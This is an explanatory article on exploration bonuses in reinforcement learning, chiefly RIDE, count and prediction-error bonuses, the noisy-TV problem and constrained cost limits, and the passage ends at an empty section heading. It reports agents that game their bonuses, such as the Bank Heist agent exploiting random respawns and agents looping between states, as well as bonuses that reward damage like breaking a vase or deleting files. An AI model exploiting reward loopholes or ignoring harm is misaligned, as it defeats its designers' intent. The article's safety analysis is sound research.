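# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning: telling useful changes from distraction and damage

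## What an exploration bonus pays for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that brought high rewards. When a task gives rewards very rarely, researchers often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it meets something new, surprising or visibly changed. The bonus keeps the agent trying things, but it doesn't indicate whether a given change was good.

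Suppose a household robot has to fetch a parcel from the next room. It can open the door, which it needs to do; flick a lamp on and off, which is harmless but doesn't help; knock over a vase, which can't be repaired; or press a button on a remote control that brings up a random picture on a television. The robot controls when the picture changes but not which picture appears. The task reward scores only what the designer asked for, which is fetching the parcel, so it is zero for all four actions. An exploration bonus can be positive for all four. Playing with the lamp or the remote is then a distraction, because it earns bonus without helping the task. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a harmful change that doesn't reduce the robot's task reward.

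### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, whether the door is open, whether the vase is whole. An *action* leads to a next state, possibly with some chance involved. If the odds depend only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process. A *policy* is the rule that picks actions from states. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which adds up all future rewards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ:

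$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifty steps ahead adds about 0.6 to the return now.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for picking up the parcel and 0 for everything before that. Until it first picks up the parcel by luck, every policy it tries looks equally good. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) includes a minimal version of this problem, a chain of states with two actions at each. One action moves the agent a step along, the other ends the attempt, and only the last state gives a reward. An agent choosing at random makes twenty correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts, and each additional state doubles the expected number of attempts. The usual simple remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent mostly takes the best action it knows and takes a random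 one with small probability ε. It hardly helps here. According to the analysis in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of A^H samples for a task with A actions and a single reward about H steps away.

Much the same happens in real benchmarks. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps and locked doors, has 24 rooms. Burda, Edwards and colleagues reported in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps.

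Small rewards along the way help if they lead to the goal. The ε-greedy analysis includes a variant in which a trail of small rewards ends in the wrong corner. The agent follows the trail, gets stuck there, and needs exponentially many attempts to find the real goal. An exploration bonus also gives the agent small rewards along the way, but they are not designed to lead to the goal.

### Adding the bonus to the task reward

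The standard recipe, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes in the same form with different letters, is a sum:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w \cdot r_{\text{bonus}}$$

Most methods still fix the weight w by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A badly chosen weight can make the bonus worth more than the task. Suppose γ = 0.99 and w = 0.1, the parcel is fifty steps away, and the episode ends when the robot picks it up. The parcel then contributes 0.6 to the return. If every press of the remote yields a bonus of 0.5 that never shrinks, pressing it forever is worth 0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, so a robot that maximises the sum keeps pressing the remote and never picks up the parcel.

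A bonus that fades is much less dangerous. If the lamp gives a bonus of 1/√n at the n-th flick, then after 10,000 flicks the discounted value of all future bonuses is about 0.1, so the parcel is worth more. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) argues that adding a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a persistent bonus can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. The paper favors bonuses that go to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings work. Another option is to shrink w over time, but shrinking it too early leaves the agent with its original exploration problem.

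Language model training sometimes adds an exploration bonus to the task reward too. *Count Counts* (2025) adds a count-based bonus to reasoning training, filters it, and scales it down so that it does not outweigh the reward for a good outcome. The evidence that language models need such a bonus is mixed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that searches for documents earned an extra 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The version without the bonus improved more, although a hardware conflict ended the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The untrained model already produced 40 to 45 different query sequences per problem, so a reward for variety had little to add.

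### Counting, predicting and measuring change

*Visit counts.* The oldest bonus pays for states the agent has rarely seen, typically 1/√N, where N is the number of visits so far. The square root has a reason: statistical uncertainty about a quantity shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. Exact counts break down in large worlds, because the agent almost never sees precisely the same state twice. (Ten objects that can each be in two positions already multiply the number of states by 1,024.) Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A model estimates the probability ρ of the current screen, learns from that screen once, and then gives a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

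$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.10 to 0.11, the screen counts as seen about 9 times. If the probability rises only to 0.101, the model was already well trained on that screen, and the count is about 90. An agent given a bonus based on these counts consistently got through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero.

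With a prediction-error bonus, the agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. The error is large where the agent has little experience, as intended, but also wherever the outcome is random. This causes the noisy TV problem, in which an endless supply of random images keeps the agent watching. Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, instead predicts the output of a neural network with random, frozen weights, which turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network is trained to reproduce the embedding from the same observation, and its squared error is the bonus. The same observation always gives the same embedding, so the target doesn't depend on chance, and the error mostly measures how much the observation differs from past ones. In a small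 test with handwritten digits, the error on a given digit fell as the training set contained more examples of it. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points in 2018, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus.

The third bonus rewards the size of the change, measured as the distance between the embeddings of the state before and after an action. This distance doesn't shrink with experience, so *RIDE* (2020), the best-known version, divides it by the square root of the number of visits to the new state within the episode.

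For a robot that sees the whole room, the definitions imply roughly these payments:

| Event | Visit count | Next-state prediction error | RND | Size of change, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | High, and the new room keeps paying for a while | High until the model has learned the room | High, and the new room keeps paying for a while | Depends on how much the view changes |
| Flicks the lamp | High at first, then fades | Near zero after a few flicks | Fades as both views become familiar | The same at every flick |
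| Breaks the vase | High, since shards on the floor are new | High, since shards scatter unpredictably | High, since shards are new | Large, once per vase |
| Presses the remote | High for every picture not seen before | High forever | High until the predictor copes with new pictures in general | Large whenever the new picture differs from the old |

In the lamp row, an exact counter treats "by the window with the lamp on" and "by the window with the lamp off" as different states, so switching the lamp once makes the whole room count as unvisited again. Breaking the vase has the same effect, but the robot cannot then go back and finish exploring the room with the vase intact.

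No column in the table distinguishes opening the door from breaking the vase. Researchers have worried more about distraction by the remote, and Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) recently proved, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, that count, prediction-error and control-seeking bonuses can all favour a random display over learning something. Damage is the worse problem when there is something valuable to break, and there is some evidence that novelty leads agents towards it. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected the task rewards it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates, where it risked losing a life in the game. They suggest that the bonus rewards such states because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016)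 had already noted, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger, and that a strategy which explores consistently over many steps could do more harm than acting at random.

### Putting a separate limit on cost

One response is to keep harm out of the reward and measure it separately. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary kind. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular form, which bounds the expected total:

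$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors on each trip. Corridor A gives a bonus of 10 at a cost of 3, corridor B gives a bonus of 6 at a cost of 1, and the expected cost per trip must not exceed 2. If the robot takes A with probability p, its expected bonus is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 1 + 2p. The bonus grows with p, but the cost limit requires p to be at most one half. The best policy therefore takes each corridor with probability one half, for an expected bonus of 8 and an expected cost of 2.

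A Lagrange multiplier λ replaces the limit with a penalty, so the robot now maximises bonus − λ · (cost − 2). At λ = 2 the two corridors tie, since 10 − 2 × 3 = 6 − 2 × 1. The robot always chooses A if λ is lower and B if it is higher. The multiplier also gives the value of a looser limit, since raising the limit from 2 to 3 would let the robot take A every time and gain 2 more bonus. The weight w in the summed reward can be interpreted similarly. Caron and colleagues note that the sum can come from maximising task reward while requiring at least some total amount of exploration, in which case w is the penalty for each unit of exploration below that amount.

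Knowing the right penalty weight λ does not quite solve the problem. At λ = 2 the robot is indifferent between the corridors, so the penalized reward gives it no reason to toss a coin, and a learner that settles on one corridor either breaks the limit or gives up 2 points of bonus. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that a fixed λ is enough the scalarization fallacy. In practice, algorithms adjust λ during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the usual rule, under which λ tends to rise while the policy violates the limit and to fall otherwise. Suppose λ starts at 1.95 and each update changes it by a tenth of the amount by which the robot is over or under the limit. The robot takes A, λ rises to 2.05, the robot takes B, λ falls back to 1.95, and the cycle repeats forever.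 The average over training is exactly right, but no single policy along the way is. Moskovitz and colleagues saw this in a simulated walker with a height limit, which swung between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run. Researchers are still working on how to damp these swings; *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the λ update as a feedback controller and reports less oscillation.

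The coin toss shows a more basic weakness of limiting average cost, which is that the robot can still take the corridor that costs 3 on half of its trips. That may be fine if a cost of 3 means a scratched floor, but if it means a broken vase, the low-cost trips do not repair it. In *Saute RL* (2022), one Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 16.65 during training on a simulated task called Car Goal, while the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 51 or more. Wachi and colleagues list stricter versions, in which the limit must hold with probability one in every episode or at every step. If the limit of 2 had to hold on every trip, the robot could never use A, and its bonus would fall from 8 to 6.

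Even a limit of zero describes the policy the designer hopes to end up with, and an untrained agent may exceed it. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, set the limit at zero but still expect their agent to enter unsafe states early in training, because it learns to recognise danger partly from them. Safe exploration methods, which try to avoid unacceptable harm during training, need more than a limit, such as prior knowledge of which states are safe.

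### The agent's doing, the task, and the damage

All of this assumes that someone has specified a penalty for breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can list every object a robot might break, and much of the research on exploration and side effects is about finding substitutes for that list. It helps to separate three questions, because a method can do well on one and be no help with the others.

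An agent can partly learn from experience whether it caused a change, if it can compare what happened with what would have happened had it done nothing. The remote is still a difficult case, because the robot caused a picture to appear but did not cause that particular picture. Only the task reward provides evidence of whether a change helps the task, and bonuses are used because that reward is scarce. Neither the task reward nor the bonus measures whether a change does harm, so that information has to come from a cost function, human judgement, or a stand-in such as whether the agent can get back to where it was.

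The answers can also occur in any combination. If the vase stands in the robot's path, knocking it over may be the fastest way to the parcel, so the change both helps the task and does damage. A bonus that perfectly singled out the agent's own effects would still reward breaking the vase, because the robot caused it.

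## RIDE: a bonus for changing the environment

RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, gives an agent a larger bonus the more it changes its environment. Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel introduced the bonus in *RIDE* in 2020. It does not distinguish desirable changes from undesirable ones, and they ended the paper by calling for algorithms that can.

RIDE is designed for procedurally generated environments, where software lays out a new maze for every episode. Bonuses based on visit counts work poorly there because a corridor with a different wall texture counts as a new state. When almost every state is new, almost all of them get the same bonus, so the agent has no guidance.

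### Training the embedding on actions

RIDE measures a change as the distance between the embeddings of consecutive observations. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried the simpler approach of computing the bonus from raw observations, the agent solved none of their tasks. The embedding network φ learns by a method from the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues published in 2017.

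Suppose the robot is in state s, takes action a and arrives in state s′. The network φ turns each of the two observations, separately, into a list of numbers. An *inverse model* receives both lists and guesses which action the robot took. A *forward model* receives the first list and the action, and predicts the second list. Training adjusts φ and both models to reduce two errors:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\log p\big(a \mid \phi(s), \phi(s')\big), \qquad L_{\text{fwd}} = \big\|\hat\phi(s') - \phi(s')\big\|^2$$

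Minimizing the inverse error trains φ to keep information that helps predict the action. If the lamp is off in the first observation and on in the second, the robot probably flicked the switch, so encoding the lamp helps. Encoding the clouds drifting past the window doesn't, because they carry no information about what the robot did. The forward error would be useless alone, because φ could reduce it to zero by giving every observation the same list. Training the inverse model as well prevents this, since identical lists can't be used to predict actions.

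ICM pays the agent for the forward model's error. RIDE trains the same networks but pays for the distance between the two embeddings:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\|_2}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s')}}$$

Here N_ep(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during the current episode.

φ must not be trained on the task reward or the bonus. Otherwise, training could raise the bonus by spreading the embeddings further apart, and the robot would get a larger bonus for the same walk around the room. Raileanu and Rocktäschel therefore gave the policy a separate network for representing the state. They also tried sharing one representation between the policy and the bonus, but it didn't work. The drawback of separating them is that φ gets no training signal about which changes the task needs.

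### How much the visit count helps

Without the count, an agent can earn the bonus indefinitely by going back and forth between two states with distant embeddings. An agent trained without the count did this in a twelve-room maze, visiting at most ten different states per episode, against about 100 for the full method. The embedding distance matters too, since an agent rewarded by the episodic count alone solved none of the tasks in that comparison.

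Some invented numbers show what the count can and can't do. Suppose each flick of the lamp moves the embedding by 0.6. In 200 flicks the robot visits "lamp on" and "lamp off" 100 times each, and collects

$$2 \sum_{n=1}^{100} \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 22$$

before discounting, or about 13 with γ = 0.99. Without the count it would collect 120 before discounting. Suppose opening the door also moves the embedding by 0.6. Doing so once pays 0.6, so an episode spent on the lamp pays far more than the door.

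However, the robot may not spend the whole episode at the lamp. If a step to an unvisited spot gives a bonus of 0.2, the lamp's bonus is no larger after about nine visits to each of its two states, because 0.6/√9 = 0.2. The count therefore limits how long the lamp distracts the robot, as long as the robot still has somewhere new to go. The count resets at the start of each episode, so the lamp can distract the robot again.

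With a panel of eight switches, the count does not reduce the bonus at all. The switches have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the robot can step through all of them by pressing one switch at a time without repeating a state. If every press moves the embedding by 0.6, then 200 presses earn the full bonus of 120.

Suppose that breaking the vase moves the embedding by 0.9. The bonus is then 50% larger than the one for opening the door. In simulated training, the vase is whole again at the start of each episode, so the agent can get the same bonus every time. Because a distance is never negative, RIDE can encourage a change or ignore it, but can't discourage it.

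### Mazes that differ in every episode

The main experiments used MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent sees a 7 × 7 square of tiles in front of it, cannot see through walls or closed doors, and receives its task reward only on success. In the multi-room tasks, it must pass through a series of connected rooms to reach a green square in the farthest one. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key in one room to reach an object behind a locked door. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes, and balls block the locked doors.

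Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared RIDE with visit counts, RND, ICM, and the learning algorithm they all use, IMPALA, without a bonus, running each with five random seeds. IMPALA alone learned nothing on any of the mazes. Other bonuses worked on the easier mazes but needed more experience than RIDE. On the hardest mazes, only RIDE obtained any task reward, even after more than 100 million frames. By then, in the twelve-room maze with large rooms, the RIDE agent had reached the goal, the count-based agent had explored about half the maze, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms.

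RIDE's advantage depends heavily on the mazes changing. When the authors repeated ObstructedMaze with the same layout in every episode, counts, RND and even IMPALA without a bonus solved it. They also trained agents with no task reward at all in ten-room mazes:

| Farthest room reached | RIDE | Visit counts | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze every episode | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| New maze every episode | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

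RIDE's results were less impressive outside MiniGrid, on fixed game levels. It matched ICM on a navigation task in Doom. On the first level of Mario, every method learned about equally well from the task reward or the bonus alone. The one exception was that combining ICM's bonus with the task reward slowed learning.

Plain counting may also compete better with RIDE than these experiments suggest. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid, though not RIDE, and found that state counts led to the best exploration when observations were compact. Performance with state counts fell sharply when the agent saw colour images.

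### Which actions earned the bonus

To find out what the agents were responding to, the authors recorded the average bonus per action over 100 episodes in a seven-room maze that RIDE, RND and ICM could all solve:

| Action | RIDE | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.0490 | 0.0032 | 0.0055 |
| Move forward | 0.0181 | 0.0026 | 0.0056 |
| Turn left or right | 0.0071 | 0.0031 | 0.0052 |

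The units differ between columns, so values can only be compared within a column. RIDE's bonus for opening a door was almost seven times its bonus for turning and 2.7 times its bonus for moving forward. RND and ICM each gave nearly the same bonus for every action.

Opening doors may have earned a larger bonus partly because a closed door hides the next room, so opening it changes many tiles in the observation at once. But turning also replaces most of what the agent sees, and it earned the smallest bonus, so the change in view can't be the whole explanation.

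The preference for objects was much weaker in ObstructedMaze, where RIDE gave a bonus of 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or a ball, and 0.0003 for ordinary moves. The door bonus was only about 1.7 times the bonus for an ordinary move, though the paper describes this as a significant reward for interacting with objects. With RND, the door bonus was 0.0034 and the bonus for an ordinary move was 0.0025, a ratio of about 1.4.

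RIDE's bonus also did not fade. In the twelve-room maze, the count, RND and ICM bonuses fell to very low values early in training, while RIDE's remained higher after 100 million frames. This is because two different states stay different however often the agent sees them, and the inverse model relies on their embeddings being different. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider this a strength, because an agent whose bonus has faded no longer has a reason to leave familiar rooms.

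A bonus that lasts also keeps competing with the task, as Caron and colleagues warn. RIDE avoided this partly by choosing the bonus's weight carefully. It searched over seven values and used 0.1 for the seven-room maze, so opening all six doors added only about 0.03 to the summed reward. In a variant of the same maze with changing colours, the trained agent averaged a task return of 0.77. Choosing the weight would be harder without a simulator in which to test several values.

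### What the embedding ignores

Raileanu and Rocktäschel argue that training doesn't push φ to encode features the agent cannot influence, so RIDE won't reward distractions. Their argument is convincing for the clouds. Liang, Liu and colleagues similarly remark in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) that ICM's inverse model can filter out visual distractions in simulated robot tasks.

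The argument doesn't cover the lamp, the vase or the remote control. Acting on any of them leaves a visible trace that the inverse model can use to infer the robot's action, whether or not the trace matters to the task. With the remote, a change of picture would be enough to infer that the robot had pressed the button. But φ processes one observation at a time, so it has to encode something about each picture for the inverse model to compare. The forward error discourages this encoding because random pictures can't be predicted, so the outcome depends on how training balances the two errors.

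In one of the paper's experiments, the maze contained a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action, a small version of the noisy TV. RIDE still worked, but ICM's performance dropped because the agent kept earning a bonus for failing to predict the next colour. ICM computes its prediction error in an embedding that it trains the same way RIDE does, so the ball would have earned ICM no bonus if that embedding had left out the colour. RIDE's success therefore probably had more to do with how it scores changes than with an embedding that left out the colour.

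The embedding can also miss changes that matter. The inverse model needs only enough information to identify the action, so if the robot's outstretched arm already shows that it pushed something, training does little to make φ encode the broken vase as well. Both models also compare consecutive observations, but if the robot leaves a tap running, the room may flood half an hour later, when nothing in the observations connects the water to the robot's action.

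### The question of desirable and undesirable impact

In an appendix, Raileanu and Rocktäschel concede that RIDE may draw an agent towards actions that greatly change the environment, even when those changes are undesirable. They tested this in a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles. Chasing the obstacles would have earned a large bonus, but the agent learned to avoid them and reach the goal.

This test is much easier than the vase example. The agent lost 1 point of task reward if it collided with something, and the episode ended, so the designer had already identified the harm and penalised it. The robot in the parcel example loses nothing by breaking the vase. The experiment shows that a sufficiently large penalty can outweigh RIDE's bonus, but not what the agent would do about damage that nobody had thought to penalise.

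The paper's conclusion proposes developing algorithms that distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, so that the agent acts safely and avoids distractions, which it defines as large changes that are no use for the task. Acting safely and avoiding distractions are different problems that require different information.

The RIDE paper offers no algorithm for either, but it suggests several ways to improve the bonus. The bonus could use symbolic information, such as "the door is open", to describe an effect. It could also account for longer-term effects, or encourage the agent to cause different kinds of change. The paper also suggests that each kind of impact might correspond to a skill, with a higher-level controller choosing among them.

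### Later bonuses for change

*Rare changes.* Parisi and colleagues, in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), proposed a bonus called C-BET, which counts changes as well as states:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

Here c is the change between two successive observations, and N(c) is how many times the agent has seen that change. The agent first explores many environments without a task and then transfers what it has learned to new ones. A bonus based on the size of a change can reward walking more than picking up a key, because a step shifts the whole view while the key is a small part of it.

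A bonus based on rarity works well for the lamp. After 1,000 flicks the robot has seen the lamp go on 500 times and off 500 times, so another flick earns a bonus of only about 1/500, even in a room the robot has never entered. Breaking a vase for the first time earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. This bonus also shrinks, but only after the robot has broken many vases. Random pictures remain a problem too, because a picture the robot has never seen is both a new state and a new change.

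*Worlds without repeated states.* RIDE's count stops working if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice. *Focus on Impact* (Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues, 2021) applied RIDE's formula to robots in photorealistic indoor scenes and replaced the exact count with an estimate. One version divides the floor into cells and counts visits to each. The other uses a pseudo-count from a model of the camera images. The robot explored better than one trained with a reward based on the true floor plans. But it could only drive forward 25 centimetres or turn 10 degrees at a time, so it changed nothing in the house except its own position, and the "impact" was a change in what its camera saw.

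A count of the wrong thing can be as bad as none. An appendix to *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) describes attempts to adapt RIDE to two tasks in MiniHack, which builds on the dungeon game NetHack. One variant counted visits to positions, the other counted on-screen messages. With six different weights and three seeds, neither obtained any positive reward. The paper's own method, E3B, keeps an embedding trained by an inverse model but drops the distance between successive states. It pays

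$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \phi(s)^\top C^{-1} \phi(s)$$

where C summarises the embeddings seen earlier in the episode. The bonus is large when an embedding points in a direction that earlier ones did not. If every place had its own separate direction, this would amount to a visit count. E3B is still in use: *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies it as one of two episodic bonuses.

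*Longer-term effects.* In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to operate a Linux desktop and rewarded it for changing the screen. One part of the bonus compares the screens immediately before and after an action. Another compares all the screens before the action with all those that come later in the episode, so a click that leads somewhere new gets credit for the later pages. Average screen diversity rose from 0.21 to 0.51, although this score measures much the same thing as the bonus. The agent began to make progress only when the bonus also rewarded surprise. *ScreenExplorer* reports that agents got stuck clicking the first news item or opening video sites. The bonus depends only on the pictures and text on the screen, so deleting a file can be rewarded as much as opening a menu.

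*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) presents C-TeC, a method that looks further ahead. It compares the future states that tend to follow an action with the future states the agent reaches overall, and gives a larger bonus when the two distributions are similar. This could protect the vase somewhat, though only by accident. Suppose half of all future states contain a broken vase, and breaking it changes nothing else. Breaking it limits the future to that half, which lowers the bonus by ln 2, or about 0.7, compared with an action that leaves both halves equally likely. However, if the robot already breaks the vase in nearly every episode, the difference almost disappears.

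*CAIMAN* (2025) trains robots that walk and move objects, and rewards causal action influence, a measure of how much the robot's action can affect its surroundings. The measure can distinguish situations where the action affects only one part of the state from those where it also affects another part. This is closer to RIDE's stated aim than measuring the distance between camera images. However, the measure still doesn't favor moving a box over smashing it. Influence can also be pointless. Viteri and colleagues show that a related bonus rewards an agent for keeping the ability to change a displayed digit.

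*Changes that matter to the task.* Liang and colleagues' method, TEB, uses the task reward to train the embedding, which RIDE does not. It places two states far apart if they differ in predicted reward or lead to states that do. Two rooms that differ only in whether the lamp is on should then be close together. When rewards are rare, however, all the distances can collapse to zero because the agent sees no differences in reward. To prevent this, TEB uses a reward predictor with a minimum level of random variation. Until the agent finds some task reward, that variation keeps the states apart, but it contains no information about which changes are useful.

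TEB also changes how the bonus adds up. It gives each state a potential Φ, its distance from an average of recent experience, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step. Over T steps the discounted bonuses sum to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This depends only on the first and last states and the time taken, so flicking the lamp on and off 200 times earns the same as standing still for 200 steps, whereas under RIDE it earned 22. A bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best for the task, a guarantee that E3B lacks. In practice, the guarantee is only approximate for TEB, because the proof treats Φ as a fixed function of the state, while TEB's Φ also depends on the action and on averages that shift during training.

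In simulated manipulation tasks with three seeds each, TEB outperformed ICM and the other baselines. Its best success rate was 98.4%, on a task that involves pushing an object back. TEB handles the vase better than RIDE does, but still incompletely. If the vase has no bearing on the task reward, an accurate version of TEB's distance doesn't distinguish the whole vase from the broken one, so the robot earns nothing for either breaking the vase or going around it.

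## The noisy television and the alarm: bonuses that pay for randomness

RIDE handled a ball that changed colour at random, but the noisy TV problem is an obstacle for agents that receive a bonus for prediction errors.

### Why the error never reaches zero

Suppose the television shows a 0 or a 1 with equal chance at each press, and the bonus is the squared error of the robot's forecast. A forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whichever digit appears, so its squared error is always 0.25. Any other forecast f has a higher average squared error, 0.25 + (f − 0.5)². The robot therefore earns an average bonus of at least 0.25 per press, however many times it has pressed before.

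A new robot doesn't yet know that the two digits are equally common. If it forecasts the average of the n digits it has seen so far, its expected error on the next one is

$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{0.25}{n}}_{\text{still to be learned}}$$

The bonus is 0.5 after one press and 0.2525 after 100. By then the robot has learned 99% of what it can learn, but its bonus has fallen by only about half. For the lamp, the noise term is zero, so the bonus disappears once the robot knows what the switch does.

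Researchers call the part of the prediction error that more data would remove epistemic uncertainty, and the rest aleatoric uncertainty. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) also separates out the error that remains because the model is too simple to represent what happens. A robot with too small a network might never predict the lamp correctly, although nothing about the lamp is random. The robot only observes the total error, so an error of 0.25 looks the same whether it comes from a coin toss or from a rule the robot hasn't worked out yet.

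Surprise also differs from information. Suppose the digit on the screen showed which of two rooms holds the parcel. It would be as hard to predict as a random digit, but after seeing it the robot would know something that remains true. *Information gain* measures this as the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, where the entropy of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p. Learning which of two equally likely rooms holds the parcel reduces the entropy from one bit to zero, so the gain is one bit. A random digit also gives one bit of surprise, but seeing it reduces the robot's uncertainty only about the digit itself.

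### Time lost in a noisy room

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a trap of this kind distracts an agent. The agent moves through an 11 × 11 maze of four rooms, from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. Its observation includes an extra number. In the bottom left room, the simulator draws this number at random between 0 and 11 at every step; everywhere else it is zero. The agent can affect the number only by entering or leaving the room.

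One of the two agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, to learn from a task reward for reaching the goal plus an RND bonus at half the weight. The other used single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL) and was given the goal state but no bonus or task reward. SGCRL trains embeddings that place an action close to the states that tend to follow it, and it favours actions whose embeddings are similar to the goal's. At first, nearly every state's embedding is similar to the goal's. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, their embeddings gradually become less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on to other states.

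| | PPO with RND | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success, ordinary maze | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success with the noisy room | About 11% | About 8% |
| Cells visited, ordinary maze (121 cells) | 82% | 90% |
| Cells visited, with the noisy room (371 cells) | 91% | 36% |

High coverage is a bad sign in the last row. The total of 371 cells would fit a noisy room that occupies 25 of the 121 floor cells, with each of those split into 11 cells, one for each range of the random number. The noisy room would then account for 275 of the 371 cells. PPO with RND visited about 338 cells, so at least 242 of them must have been in that room. The agent hardly had to move to visit them, because an agent standing still there is counted as visiting a new cell whenever the number changes.

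PPO with RND also spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as SGCRL did, and kept doing so after it had found the goal. It still succeeded in about four fifths of its attempts. The noise took up a lot of its time but reduced its success only modestly, so the success figures alone would have made the two agents look about equally robust. Because the agents differ in much more than the bonus, and Bastankhah and colleagues did not report PPO without RND, the comparison can't show how much of the wasted time the bonus caused.

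They also ran a test that resembles the lamp more than the television. They added a third dimension to the maze, through which the agent could move freely, although the start and the goal were both on the bottom level. PPO with RND visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, and SGCRL visited about 40%. SGCRL did better, but it still visited about 530 cells, more than four times the number on the bottom level. Its advantage presumably comes from having the goal state, which provides some information about relevance that novelty bonuses lack.

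### Subtracting the expected noise

The 2021 repair by Mavor-Parker and colleagues trains a network to make two forecasts, one of the next observation and one of how far off that forecast will be. With e for the actual error and σ² for the predicted squared error, training minimises

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

The network can shrink the first term by predicting a large error, but this increases the second term. With λ = 1, the best prediction σ² for the two-digit television is 0.25. The bonus is e² − ησ², so with η = 1 the bonus for watching the television is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Opening a door for the first time should still produce a positive bonus if the error is larger than the network predicted.

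In MiniGrid mazes where one otherwise useless action scrambled about half of the next observation, an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus explored far less than it did without the noise. The repaired agent was almost unaffected. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested Mario and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Their agent beat RND and ICM when this action was available but lost to both when it wasn't. For these games they set η to 2. With that setting, a well-trained network would give a bonus of −0.25 per press for the two-digit television. This penalizes randomness rather than giving it no bonus, which could be a drawback if the route to the goal is unpredictable.

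The Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze, contains an unintended trap. Whenever the car leaves and re-enters the maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained on ICM's bonus alone learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. It covered much less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The repaired agent covered more of the maze and scored poorly. The distraction happened to raise the score, which is a good reason not to use game scores to measure exploration.

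The subtraction is only as accurate as the predicted error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from ignorance, and that its estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, which are the ones an exploring agent is supposed to find.

### Paying for improvement

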